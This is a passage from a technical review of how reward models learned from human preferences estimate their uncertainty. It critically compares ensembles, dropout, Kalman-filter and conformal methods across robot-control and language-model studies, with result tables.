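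Shin and colleagues made the most direct comparison of ensembles and dropout. They took both the clips for comparison and the data for training the policy entirely from recordings of earlier behaviour. Their ensemble had seven networks with different random seeds, and their dropout model was one network with dropout in the last layer and 30 masks. With each model, they chose queries by vote disagreement or by information gain, and a program labelled the queries without errors. In the mazes, training began with 5 labels and each round added one. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, it began with 50 and each round added ten.

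Shin and colleagues trained the policy with advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which imitates the recorded actions and gives more weight to those followed by high reward. If all the rewards are zero, AWR copies the data, which gives a good policy if the data is good. They therefore checked how well policies did when trained with zero or constant rewards. On one HalfCheetah dataset, a policy trained with a constant reward scored 97, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is a policy trained on the true reward. Only five of the 16 datasets passed their test for whether the reward mattered. The table gives the mean scores over three seeds on those five, and the last row counts wins over random queries on all 16.

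| Dataset | Random queries | Ensemble, disagreement | Ensemble, information gain | Dropout, disagreement | Dropout, information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 | 88.0 | 61.3 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 | 52.6 | 44.4 |
| HalfCheetah, random behaviour | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 | 84.4 | 91.7 |
| Flow Merge (motorway traffic) | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 84.2 |
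| Kitchen robot | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 | 48.5 | 65.4 |
| Wins over random, of 16 | – | 14 | 10 | 4, and 1 tie | 6 |

Ensemble disagreement beat random queries on four of the five datasets, and dropout disagreement beat them on one. Shin and colleagues write that ensemble disagreement won on all five, but their table shows it well behind on Flow Merge. The kitchen dataset is also a doubtful case, because the policy trained on zero rewards scored the same, to one decimal place, as the one trained on the true reward.

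Three seeds are enough to suggest which method is better, but not how much better. An appendix replaces the mean with the interquartile mean, which with three runs gives the middle run two-thirds of the weight. With this change, ensemble disagreement's lead over random queries falls from 14.8 points to 0.8 in the medium maze and from 17.6 to 2.3 on HalfCheetah, but grows from 25 to 63 in the kitchen. Ensemble disagreement still beats random queries on all 15 datasets in the appendix, which omits Flow Merge, while dropout disagreement beats them on five.

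### Good labels, poor policies

Dropout did not pick bad queries, according to another of Shin and colleagues' tables, which shows how often each reward model predicted the right winner in new pairs on six tasks. After ten rounds, accuracy was higher with dropout disagreement than with random queries on all six, and it matched or beat accuracy with ensemble disagreement on four. In the medium maze, the accuracy was 69% with random queries, 78% with ensemble disagreement and 80% with dropout disagreement. Yet dropout's policy scored lowest at that point, with 52.6 against 71.6 for random queries and 86.4 for ensemble disagreement.

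Something other than the choice of labels must therefore have hurt the dropout policies. Small errors in the reward may affect a policy more than they affect how often the model predicts the winner of a comparison correctly, or AWR may have worked badly with the dropout model's rewards. Shin and colleagues also tried conservative Q-learning, which learns the value of each action and lowers its estimates for actions missing from the data. With this learner, dropout disagreement scored 102.3 in the small maze, random queries 87.0 and ensemble disagreement 54.8. In the medium maze, ensemble information gain scored 115.4 and dropout disagreement 1.6. Shin and colleagues suggest that dropout works better with conservative Q-learning and ensembles with AWR, but the scores vary so much, with three seeds, that any ranking of the methods is fragile.

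The number of dropout masks does not explain the poor policies either. In the hopping task also used to test ensemble size, policies trained with 15, 30 and 60 masks scored 1,034, 1,054 and 1,062 when comparisons were chosen by disagreement, and 1,064, 1,117 and 1,087 when they were chosen by information gain. A constant reward did better than all of these, as it did with the ensembles.

On HalfCheetah, the advantage of ensemble disagreement was largest with 50 initial labels and smaller with 25 or 100. Shin and colleagues think that 25 labels are too few for the disagreement to mean much, while 100 random labels are already enough to train a good reward model. If so, active learning would help only within a limited range of label budgets.

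### A posterior over 200 directions

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, compared each method with a version of itself that chose comparisons at random. This separates the effect of how comparisons are chosen from the effect of how the method learns from the labels. They tested an ensemble, dropout, two other approximations and their own method, PreferenceEKF. It uses an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy measurements. The reward network's weights are the hidden quantity, and each label is a measurement.

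A covariance matrix over all the weights would be too large, so PreferenceEKF tracks only 200 directions. It first trains the network on eight labelled comparisons and records the weights along the way. The main directions in which they moved become the columns of a matrix A, and the final weights become a fixed point θ*. Every later set of weights has the form θ* + Az, where z has 200 entries and a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. For each new label y, which is 1 or 0, let q be the predicted probability of a 1 and h the gradient of q with respect to z. The update is

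k = Σh / (hᵀΣh + v), μ ← μ + k(y − q), Σ ← Σ − k hᵀΣ,

where v is an assumed noise variance. A surprising label moves the mean further, and any label narrows the distribution only in directions that affect the prediction. In the two-feature example, with both weights in the subspace, labels along x1 would narrow w1 and leave w2 at its prior width, as they should.

The width in w1 would still be wrong, because v is fixed at 0.07. The true variance of a label is q(1 − q), which is 0.16 at q = 0.8 and 0.25 at q = 0.5. The formula above therefore counts one label as about 2.3 labels at q = 0.8 and about 3.6 at q = 0.5. Zhou and Biyik found the method sensitive to v, and it overfit when they combined a small v with a wide prior.

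The choice of subspace can also hide uncertainty. If the eight initial comparisons in the two-feature example never varied x2, training would move the weights only along w1, and the subspace would leave w2 fixed. Random directions don't depend on the first labels, so they let PreferenceEKF start without any. They did worse than the learned directions in small subspaces but about as well in larger ones.

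### What choosing the labels added

The main experiment covered 12 datasets of simulated robots, robot hands and mazes, with 12 seeds each. After the eight initial labels, each method selected 60 more pairs to label from a pool of 150,000, either by information gain or at random. The simulated labeller mislabelled roughly 5–15% of the pairs. The ensemble had five members, and the other methods drew 100 samples. The score is the area under the curve of log-likelihood on new comparisons, so it rewards fast learning as well as a good final fit. The last column below is derived from the two before it.

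| Method | Gain from active queries | PreferenceEKF's lead, active queries | PreferenceEKF's lead, random queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Normal approximation (Laplace) | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| MCMC on the last layer | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | – | – |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

The ensemble gained by far the most from choosing its own queries, and dropout gained nothing. PreferenceEKF's gain of 0.01 was not statistically significant, and Zhou and Biyik conclude that its active version is on par with random queries. Its lead over the ensemble is larger with random queries than with active ones. PreferenceEKF learns better from a few labels, but there is no clear sign that it chooses queries better. It may also have had less to gain because it already fitted well.

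Dropout's result is weak evidence of how well it would choose queries with a well-fitted reward model, because the model here was so poor. In a smaller test with three seeds, dropout's final log-likelihood ranged from −0.61 to −0.82 as the number of masks varied. Always predicting 50% would score −0.69 in natural logarithms. The ensemble in the same test improved from −0.52 with five members to −0.31 with 100, while PreferenceEKF stayed between −0.22 and −0.29. A larger ensemble would therefore probably have come closer to PreferenceEKF in the main experiment, but with five samples each, PreferenceEKF still did best.

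PreferenceEKF was also much faster, mainly because it updates on only the newest label, while the other methods retrain on all the labels. With active queries, it took 12 minutes, about a fifth of the ensemble's time, while last-layer MCMC took 13 hours.

When vote disagreement replaced information gain as the selection rule, neither PreferenceEKF nor last-layer MCMC beat its random baseline. Shin and colleagues had found the opposite for ensembles, where disagreement won on 14 datasets and information gain on ten. Label noise is a likely reason, because vote disagreement works better with labellers that never err, such as the program Shin and colleagues used, than with noisy ones.

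In Zhou and Biyik's tests, better reward models did not produce better policies. Policies trained on the learned rewards reached similar returns for all five methods, equal to or slightly below those from the true reward. This may be partly because many of the datasets come from the same collection in which Shin and colleagues found that the reward often hardly matters.

Other recent work also finds that uncertainty is only one consideration in choosing clips. *LEMUR* (2026), a method for learning from teachers with conflicting preferences, improved modestly when it chose the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times larger than needed, but the amount of behaviour each query covered mattered more. It measured uncertainty by entropy, which is high for near-ties as well as for unfamiliar behaviour. *SENIOR* (2025) selects pairs by how distinct their motions are and reports faster learning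 in robot manipulation, though it also changes how the robot explores.

### Uncertainty as a reason to explore

Selection rules can only choose among clips that exist. If an agent never opens a door, no query can show whether the labeller wants the door open. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore paid the agent for visiting states where the reward models disagree. Their method, RUNE, trains the policy on

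r̄(s,a) + β_t · s_r(s,a), with β_t = β_0(1 − ρ)ᵗ,

where r̄ and s_r are the mean and standard deviation of three reward models, β_t is the size of the bonus at training step t and ρ is its rate of decay. The three models train on the same labels from different starting weights, in different random batches.

Liang and colleagues added the bonus to PEBBLE, an existing preference-learning algorithm, and tested both versions on simulated robot-arm tasks with five runs each.

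| Task | Labels | Success without bonus | Success with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 5,000 | 0.94 ± 0.08 | 0.99 ± 0.02 |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 10,000 | 0.80 ± 0.40 | 1.00 ± 0 |
| Unlock a door | 2,500 | 0.64 ± 0.45 | 0.80 ± 0.40 |
| Open a door | 2,000 | 0.90 ± 0.20 | 1.00 ± 0 |

The bonus helped in all four rows, but the evidence is weaker than the averages suggest. Four perfect runs and one complete failure would give 0.80 ± 0.40, so one run may account for the whole improvement in the sweeping task. RUNE also learned faster than three exploration bonuses that ignore the reward models, which is better evidence that disagreement between reward models carries useful information. *UBP2* (2026) extends the idea by planning ahead for uncertain states, and it measures epistemic uncertainty with a divergence between the reward models' predictions.

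A bonus can also do harm. Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, taught a small quadrotor to fly continuous loops with a method called REC, which has three parts. The first puts the ensemble's spread into the loss by replacing the Bradley–Terry probability with

Φ( (m1 − m2) / √(s1² + s2²) ),

where Φ is the normal distribution function, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of each clip's total reward. The second is a random bonus that grows with the disagreement, as in RUNE. The third resets the worst ensemble member to random weights before each retraining.

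| Version, with 1,000 simulated labels | Walking robot | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
| Standard preference learning | 719 ± 9 | 239 ± 158 |
| + spread in the loss | 778 ± 66 | 281 ± 187 |
| + exploration bonus | 829 ± 56 | 154 ± 174 |
| + resetting (REC) | 815 ± 43 | 382 ± 81 |
| Trained on the true reward | 931 ± 12 | 432 ± 191 |

On the quadrotor, the bonus cut the score almost in half unless it was combined with resetting. Merk and colleagues argue that ensemble members drift towards the same predictions over time, which makes their disagreement unreliable, and that resetting keeps them different. But the drop in score could be due to chance, because there were only three seeds and the standard deviations were above 150. REC picks some of its queries by ensemble disagreement and some at random, but the ablations don't compare the two methods.

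REC's spread is also not that of a posterior. Its loss includes a penalty that pulls the average standard deviation per step towards 0.05, so the average spread cannot narrow freely as labels accumulate. The formula for s also treats the steps of a clip as independent, which can make s about eight times too small for a clip of 60 steps. The spread may still be good enough for exploration, which only requires the agent to know which states are less familiar than others.

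### Labellers who are not programs

Error-free simulated labels make any rule that seeks out close calls look better than it is. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, therefore built simulated teachers with human-like flaws. One picks the wrong clip 10% of the time, one chooses at random according to the Bradley–Terry model, and one gives more weight to the end of a clip. Two leading algorithms that use disagreement to choose queries did fairly well with correct labels but often poorly with the first two teachers. On a difficult walking task, allowing the teacher to call a tie worked better than forcing a choice. More recent benchmarks have adopted similar teachers. For example, *PB²* (2025) assigns random labels to pairs with nearly equal returns.

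Real preferences can differ from a simulated reward by more than random noise. In the quadrotor study, a person labelled about 1,000 pairs of flights. Excluding ties, the labels agreed with the hand-written reward function only 61% of the time, even though the same person had designed that function.

Active queries have shown no clear advantage in the tests with human labels. Shin and colleagues asked six people for 100 labels each on the medium maze, and each method learned from 15 of them. They collected the labels beforehand because the ensemble could not retrain quickly enough between questions. Averaged over the six people, the policies scored 119.8 with random queries, 117.3 with ensemble disagreement and 105.8 with dropout disagreement. When they pooled all 600 labels, the policies scored 122.5 with random queries and 122.6 with ensemble disagreement. Shin and colleagues attribute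 the lack of a clear advantage to the small pools, since 100 pairs give a selection rule little to choose from.

In Zhou and Biyik's own test with crowdsourced human labels, none of their five methods fitted the labels well, and none did better with active queries than with random ones. Rather than pointing to pool size, they suspect that the annotators wanted different things. In that case, no single reward function would fit the labels, however well a method chose its comparisons.

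## Tests on reward models built from language models

The reward networks in most of the robot and game experiments started from random weights. A reward model for text starts from a language model that has already learned to predict the next word across a huge body of writing, which is called pretraining. Fine-tuning on comparisons only adjusts that model, so a few thousand comparisons can be enough to teach it a preference. However, starting from a pretrained model also means that the members of an ensemble no longer start from different random weights.

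### What the members have in common

To make one member, developers usually copy the language model, replace its last layer with a random linear layer that outputs a reward, and fine-tune the result. Before fine-tuning, member k gives an answer with embedding e the reward w_k · e, where the random weights w_k are its own and e is the same for every member. If each weight has variance v, the members' reward differences between two answers have variance

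v ‖e − e′‖².

The initial disagreement therefore depends only on how far apart the pretrained model's embeddings of the two answers are. If a summary with a wrong date has almost the same embedding as the correct one, every ensemble member initially gives them about the same score. Fine-tuning every layer can separate the two embeddings, but the members start from the same features, so they may learn the same distinctions and overlook the same ones.

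An ensemble cannot detect an error that all its members make. If the errors of any two members have a correlation of 0.9, only a tenth of the error variance differs between members. Averaging infinitely many members would then reduce the typical error by just 5%, and their standard deviation would be a third of the remaining error. If the standard deviation understated the error by the same factor everywhere, the ensemble would still rank comparisons correctly by uncertainty. The ranking goes wrong when members share much of their error on some comparisons and little on others.

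### Gleave and Irving's active-learning test

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether such an ensemble can choose useful comparisons. They used human comparisons of machine-written summaries of Reddit posts, 92,858 for training and 50,719 for testing. Another 2,284 comparisons, about news articles, tested performance on unfamiliar material. Their main model was a small version of DeepMind's Gopher with 417 million parameters. For each member, they randomly initialised a new last layer and gave every comparison an independently drawn weight of 0 or 2, with equal probability, then fine-tuned the whole network.

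The algorithm could request 4,096 labels. For each label, it drew 16 comparisons at random and picked one. Gleave and Irving tried three rules for picking. Uncertainty sampling takes the comparison with a predicted probability closest to 50%. The variance rule takes the comparison where the members' predicted probabilities vary most. Thompson sampling draws a member at random and takes the comparison with the highest reward according to that member.

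Over five runs, none of the three rules did significantly better than picking at random on either kind of text. The result was the same with 1,024 labels.

With uncertainty sampling, many predictions near 50% reflect noise that no label will remove, because people often disagree about summaries. With Thompson sampling, the highest reward among 16 different posts may mean very little, because a reward model's arbitrary constant can change from post to post. The variance rule has neither problem, so its failure is the most informative of the three.

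A better choice of 4,096 comparisons could also hardly have raised accuracy by much more than the noise between runs, because even when trained on all 92,858 comparisons, the 417-million-weight model agreed with the human label only 61.8% of the time, give or take 3 points. Gleave and Irving add that an algorithm allowed to write new pairs of summaries might find more informative ones than the data set contains.

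### The test with a known labeller

The failure of the variance rule had at least three possible causes: poor uncertainty estimates, a poor rule, or a data set in which every comparison is about equally informative. To test the estimates directly, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labellers with a reward model trained on the full data set. They drew labels at random from its predicted probabilities and trained ensembles on part of the data. Because they knew the true probability of every label, they could measure the ensemble's error on each comparison as the KL divergence between its prediction and the true probability. They then computed the rank correlation between this error and the variance across ensemble members.

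The correlation between estimated uncertainty and error rose from 0.25 with three ensemble members to 0.36 with 42, the highest value in any of the tests. Larger language models did slightly better than smaller ones. Because 0.36 squared is about 0.13, Gleave and Irving conclude that the estimates explain at most 13% of the variance in error, and that these poor estimates are largely why active learning failed.

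That conclusion is a little too harsh, because even an exact posterior would score well below 1. A posterior standard deviation gives the typical size of an error, but the error on one comparison can be close to zero or more than twice that size. If the standard deviations followed a lognormal distribution and typically differed from their median by a factor of 1.65, the rank correlation between the exact variances and the squared errors would be about 0.45. A score of 0.36 could come from a poor estimate, or from a good one on a data set where the uncertainty doesn't vary much.

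Gleave and Irving extrapolate that ensembles with thousands of members might give adequate estimates, which seems optimistic. If the members' predictions are roughly normal, the standard error of a variance estimate is 100% of the true variance with three members and 22% with 42. Much of the rise from 0.25 to 0.36 may come from this reduction in sampling error, and larger ensembles would have little of that error left to remove.

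They also compared ensembles with and without bootstrapping. The correlation tended to be slightly higher with bootstrapping, but the 95% confidence intervals overlapped for every model size. The number of members mattered more than bootstrapping did. This is the most direct evidence on bootstrapping for language reward models, but it covers only the crudest scheme, in which each member trains on only half the comparisons. On images with uneven label noise, keeping 90% of the data had worked better than keeping half, and nobody has repeated that comparison on summaries.

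### How good calibration and poor epistemic estimates can coexist

The same ensembles made well-calibrated predictions. Gleave and Irving sorted the comparisons into ten groups by the model's confidence, and in each group the share of correct predictions was close to the predicted probability. Calibration improved with more data and with larger models.

In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Irving explained why the two findings don't conflict. Calibration concerns the total uncertainty about a label, and the ensemble had failed only to divide that total into its epistemic and aleatoric parts. He gave the example of someone who assigns heads a 50% chance both before a coin toss and after it, while the coin is hidden under a hand. Both estimates are perfectly calibrated, but asking how the coin landed is useful only after the toss.

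The same thing can happen with comparisons. Suppose a data set has two kinds of pairs, and every ensemble member predicts 70% for every pair.

| Kind of pair | True probabilities | Prediction | Epistemic variance | Label noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% for every pair | 70% | 0 | 0.21 |
| B | 50% for half the pairs, 90% for the rest | 70% | 0.04 | 0.17 |

Predictions of 70% come true 70% of the time for both A and B pairs, so they are perfectly calibrated. The ensemble's members all agree, so it reports zero epistemic uncertainty for both kinds. The model has nothing left to learn about A pairs, but more labels could teach it to tell the two sorts of B pairs apart.

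Gleave and Irving suspect that the shared pretrained model causes this kind of agreement. They describe a trade-off in which staying close to that model reduces the number of labels needed but leaves the ensemble members too similar for their disagreement to reveal uncertainty. They could not confirm the suspected cause because they had no ensemble whose members came from different pretrained models. On the podcast AXRP, Irving said that the common starting point probably contributed but that he was not confident it was the only cause. Later experiments that varied the pretraining seed and optimised a policy provide better evidence.

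### Choosing which answers to compare

Two years later, *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) reported large savings in human feedback with a similar ensemble. It used ten small heads on a frozen copy of Google's Gemini Nano, each regularised towards its own initial weights. The regularisation weakened in proportion to the number of labels collected, as it should for a prior. All the heads trained on the same comparisons, without bootstrapping.

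For each question, Gemini Nano generated 100 answers and the algorithm chose two of them to compare. The labeller was a program built on the much larger Gemini Pro. It chose between the two answers at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry model. When it labelled the same pair twice, the labels agreed only about 62% of the time. Dwaracherla and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the two answers.

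- Passive exploration takes two answers at random.
- Boltzmann exploration favours answers with a high predicted reward, using a single network and no uncertainty estimate.
- Infomax takes the pair on which the heads' preference probabilities vary most, so it is the same as Gleave and Irving's variance rule.
- Double Thompson sampling draws two heads at random and takes the favourite answer of each, drawing again if they coincide.

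The researchers had each learned reward model pick the best of 100 new answers and recorded how often the program preferred that pick to an ordinary Gemini Nano answer. Double Thompson sampling did best over five runs. With about 3,000 labels, it matched what passive exploration achieved with 30,000. Infomax learned quickly at first and then fell far behind, probably because it kept requesting labels for answers that earlier labels had already shown to be poor.

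Both of these rules used an ensemble of heads, so the gap between them shows how much the selection rule matters. The gap between double Thompson sampling and Boltzmann exploration is harder to interpret, because Boltzmann exploration also used a single network and so lacked the benefit of averaging.

Several differences could explain why this test succeeded where Gleave and Irving's failed. A hundred answers give 4,950 possible pairs for every question, whereas Gleave and Irving's test used 16 ready-made comparisons. Gleave and Irving also wanted accurate predictions on typical pairs of summaries, while here the reward model only had to identify the best of 100 answers. Random pairs seldom include answers that good, so concentrating on promising answers helps even without an uncertainty estimate. Finally, the program followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, which people do not.

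Dwaracherla and colleagues also tested the uncertainty estimates on joint predictions of several labels, which can separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty when single predictions cannot. They drew two comparisons, sampled repeatedly from those two, and scored the probability the model gave to the whole set of labels. After 40,000 labels, the ensemble and a single network were about equally good at predicting one label, but the ensemble was much better at predicting sets. Its spread was therefore informative even though its members shared a language model. However, a single network is a weak baseline for this test, because it has no epistemic uncertainty and treats repeated labels as independent.

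In their tests, the benefit of adding heads to the ensemble levelled off at around ten. Gleave and Irving thought far more were necessary, but Thompson sampling uses only one or two heads at a time and doesn't need to estimate a variance.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group at Google DeepMind, goes beyond frozen heads by updating the reward model and the language model continually as labels arrive. With fewer than 20,000 labels, its algorithm matched a standard method that used 200,000 labels collected in advance. Asghari and colleagues extrapolate that the gain would grow to a thousandfold with a million labels. The tenfold reduction in labels doesn't measure the ensemble's contribution, because uncertainty estimates were only one of several changes, including continual updating and a small positive adjustment to each reward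 signal.

### Redundant batches

Melo and colleagues used the same human labels as Gleave and Irving and offered two explanations for the negative result. The first is that approximate posteriors for language models are biased. The second is that scoring comparisons one at a time produces redundant batches. To show this redundancy, they trained an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model with 7 billion weights, and in each round requested labels for the 320 comparisons with the highest information gain. Only about 70% of the posts in a typical batch were distinct. Some posts appeared more than ten times in the first batch, each time with a different pair of summaries.

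Their remedy, BAL-PM, adds a reward for variety. It scores a comparison about post x by

information gain + 0.01 · [log D(x) − ψ(n(x) + 1)].

D(x) is twice the distance between the embeddings of x and its 13th nearest neighbour among all the posts, so it is large for unusual posts. n(x) counts the posts already chosen within that neighbourhood, and ψ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. The first chosen neighbour lowers a post's score by 0.01 and the second by a further 0.005. The algorithm updates n(x) after every choice, without retraining the ensemble, so a batch cannot fill up with the same few posts.

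On Reddit posts, BAL-PM reached the same log-likelihood as random choice with 33% fewer labels, while information gain alone was no better than random, as in Gleave and Irving's test. On news articles, information gain alone did better than random choice, and BAL-PM needed 68% fewer labels. The reduction on Reddit posts was about the same with language models of 70 and 140 billion weights, so a larger model did not fix the weakness of information gain. The improvement is small in absolute terms. Most log-likelihoods on Reddit posts lie between about −0.63 and −0.61, and predicting 50% every time would score −0.69.

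Redundancy is a better explanation for Melo and colleagues' results with their own batches than for the earlier negative result. Gleave and Irving's algorithm chose one comparison from each random set of 16, and the pool covers about 14,000 different posts, so the same post could not appear many times in quick succession. Their negative result needs another explanation, such as poor uncertainty estimates or limited room for improvement.

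The ablations give some support to the ensemble's uncertainty estimates. BAL-PM did worse without the information gain, so variety alone does not explain its success. It also did much worse when its score used total instead of epistemic uncertainty. Small networks on one frozen language model can therefore separate epistemic uncertainty from the rest well enough to be useful, at least on this data set.

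Researchers still disagree about whether active selection helps with current language models. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares active and random selection at equal label budgets in online DPO, where the language model generates new answers as it trains, and finds random selection hard to beat. It selects by the language model's own uncertainty and then by the difference in reward, so it does not test selection by disagreement between reward models. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses disagreement among an ensemble of heads on a frozen model to decide which answers to label. *POETS* (2026) brings back the bootstrap for ensembles of language models and gives each new example a random Poisson weight, which suits data that arrive one at a time. It rejects dropout as a weak proxy for epistemic uncertainty, citing the older finding that the spread of dropout's predictions does not narrow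 with more data.

### The measures in *RewardUQ*

Unlike the studies above, *RewardUQ* compares several kinds of uncertainty estimate under the same conditions: ensembles of heads, ensembles of adapters, dropout with 20 masks on DPO's implicit rewards, and a normal approximation to the posterior over the last layer's weights, which it calls a Bayesian linear head. Every ensemble member trains on the full data set, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of bootstrapping.

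Its simplest measure is the win rate, the share of held-out comparisons in which the preferred answer gets the higher reward. To judge the uncertainty, *RewardUQ* gives each answer an interval,

r̄ ± b · s,

where r̄ is the estimated reward, s is its standard deviation and b is a fixed multiple. A prediction is confident if the two answers' intervals don't overlap. Let T and F be the numbers of true and false predictions, and let CT and CF be the numbers of these that are confident. The ranking score is

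CT / (T + 0.2·F) − CF / (F + 0.2·T).

It rises when confident predictions are correct and falls when they are wrong. The factor of 0.2 is a compromise between scoring only confidence and scoring both confidence and accuracy.

This score can favour a model that is always confident. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 comparisons right and is confident about 40 of the right ones and 4 of the wrong ones. Its confident predictions are correct 91% of the time, and it scores 40/84 − 4/36 = 0.37. If the intervals shrank to nothing, every prediction would be confident and the score would rise to 80/84 − 20/36 = 0.40, even though the intervals would no longer help separate right predictions from wrong ones. *RewardUQ* acknowledges that its score involves trade-offs that may not match every use.

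Two calibration measures are meant to keep the intervals reasonable. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins and averages the gap between the predicted and observed probabilities:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m/n) · |observed share in bin m − average prediction in bin m|,

where n_m of the n predictions fall in bin m. Each comparison enters twice, once in each order, because the order of two answers is arbitrary. The expected bound calibration error (EBCE) does the same for the upper and lower bounds on the preference probability but counts only violations. If the upper bounds in a bin average 80% and the observed share is 85%, the bin contributes 5 points. If the share is 60%, it contributes nothing.

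Neither ECE nor EBCE can confirm that the intervals have the right width. ECE doesn't depend on them, since it concerns total uncertainty, like Gleave and Irving's calibration test. Intervals so wide that every probability bound is 0% or 100% have an EBCE of zero. Intervals of zero width have an EBCE of half the ECE. When choosing settings, *RewardUQ* requires an ECE below 0.05 and an EBCE below 0.01, so a network with no uncertainty estimate would pass if its ECE were below 0.02.

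### No overall winner

*RewardUQ* chose the settings using about 62,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a data set of rated chatbot answers. It also trained every method on two other data sets, of 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and tested the methods on RewardBench, which covers chat, harder chat questions, safety and reasoning. The base models were general language models from the Qwen 3 family, with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, and Skywork reward models, with up to 8 billion weights. Skywork's developers had made these reward models by fine-tuning Qwen 3 on about 26 million preference pairs.

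The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings but scored below the head ensemble after training on UltraFeedback. The choice of base model mattered more than the choice of method. With a general language model as the base, the head ensemble and the Bayesian head, which keep the model frozen, did worse than adapters and dropout, which change it. Both did markedly better with a Skywork model, whose features already suited the task. *RewardUQ* concludes that most earlier studies, which started from general models, could have done better with a different base model.

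Starting from Skywork also makes the shared-features problem harder to see. The base model has learned from roughly 400 times as many comparisons as UltraFeedback provides, and every head inherits its errors. The spread between heads reflects only the new comparisons. Better features can therefore raise the ranking score by making more predictions correct, even if the spread is no better at revealing errors the heads share.

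| Measure | Result on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| ECE | Mostly below 0.10 |
| EBCE | Mostly below 0.04, with a sharp rise for the head ensemble on the 32-billion-weight Qwen model |
| Win rate | Rises or levels off as models grow |
| Confident true predictions | More frequent with Skywork models than with general ones |
| Confident false predictions | Fall more slowly than confident true ones rise as models grow |

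The methods were about equally well calibrated on the two Qwen models that *RewardUQ* examines most closely, which have 0.6 and 4 billion weights. The smaller model made more predictions near 50% and was slightly overconfident in predictions further from 50%. The ranking score improved less and less as model size increased, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence.

Several design choices make it hard to attribute any difference to the uncertainty method. Adapters and dropout were tested only on the smaller models. Dropout also used a different training method, DPO. Its selected rates for those models were only 0.05 or 0.1, so its samples stayed close together.

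The Bayesian head's intervals are also much narrower than a Bayesian calculation should give. In the exact curvature, each label has a weight of q(1 − q), which is at most 1/4. *RewardUQ* follows earlier work in omitting these weights to save computation, so every label counts at least four times as much as it should. In the two-feature example with ten labels, this would reduce the standard deviation of w1 from 0.70 to 0.31. The multiple b is 0.5 for this method but 2 for the head ensemble and dropout, which would narrow the interval further, to ±0.16. The Bayesian head may therefore have led partly because the score can reward unwarranted confidence.

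### Ratings instead of comparisons

In a second side-by-side test, Pan, Yang and colleagues compared dropout and deep ensembles with a range of other methods, including their own, UARM (*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, June 2026). The reward models learned from numerical ratings of helpfulness in HelpSteer, overall scores in UltraFeedback and severity of harm in PKU-SafeRLHF. All the methods started from the same existing reward model, based on Llama 3.

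UARM is one of a family of interval methods that don't approximate a posterior. It trains one network to predict several quantiles of the rating, such as the values that 10% and 90% of ratings should fall below. It then checks the predictions on a held-back fifth of the training data and widens or narrows the intervals until they contain the chosen share of ratings, here 90%. This last step, called conformal calibration, guarantees 90% coverage on average for new data that resemble the held-back data, but not for unfamiliar answers. It also requires observed ratings, which comparisons between answers don't provide.

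To score a method, Pan and colleagues ranked the test examples by the method's uncertainty estimates, kept the more certain half and measured how well the predicted ratings matched the actual ratings in that half. The table gives the share of variance explained (R², higher is better) and the mean squared error (MSE, lower is better) for some of the methods. The first row uses a random half instead.

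| Method | HelpSteer R² | HelpSteer MSE | UltraFeedback R² | UltraFeedback MSE | PKU-SafeRLHF R² | PKU-SafeRLHF MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty estimate | 0.357 | 0.611 | 0.563 | 1.481 | 0.850 | 0.173 |
| Dropout | 0.369 | 0.437 | 0.607 | 0.949 | 0.863 | 0.073 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.395 | 0.433 | 0.632 | 0.473 | 0.881 | 0.110 |
| Packed ensemble | 0.462 | 0.476 | 0.710 | 0.491 | 0.905 | 0.103 |
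| Conformalised quantile regression | 0.409 | 0.432 | 0.623 | 0.406 | 0.881 | 0.147 |
| CLEAR | 0.521 | 0.396 | 0.770 | 0.432 | 0.940 | 0.060 |
| UARM | 0.543 | 0.387 | 0.794 | 0.383 | 0.985 | 0.013 |

A packed ensemble fits several small members into one network. The last three rows are interval methods. UARM ranks first in every column and also on mean absolute error, but its developers ran the comparison and don't report how much the results vary between runs.

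Dropout and the deep ensemble both beat the random half on every measure in the table. The deep ensemble does better than dropout on six of the nine scores, including R² on all three data sets. Dropout has the lower squared error on PKU-SafeRLHF and the lower absolute error on two of the three data sets.

The largest gap between the ensemble and dropout is on UltraFeedback, where the ensemble's squared error is half that of dropout but its R² is barely higher. R² is one minus the squared error divided by the variance of the ratings, so the table implies that this variance was about 1.3 in the half of the answers the ensemble kept and 2.4 in the half dropout kept. The difference in squared error therefore overstates the ensemble's advantage, because the ensemble kept answers with more similar ratings, which are easier to predict.

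Measuring error on only the half of the predictions a method is most certain about also favours methods that recognise noisy ratings, because leaving those ratings out reduces the error whether or not more data would help. This suits quantile methods, which learn the spread of the ratings directly. An ensemble of ordinary networks measures only disagreement between its members, so it could score worse than a quantile method even if it estimated epistemic uncertainty perfectly.

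## Tests when a policy is optimised against the reward

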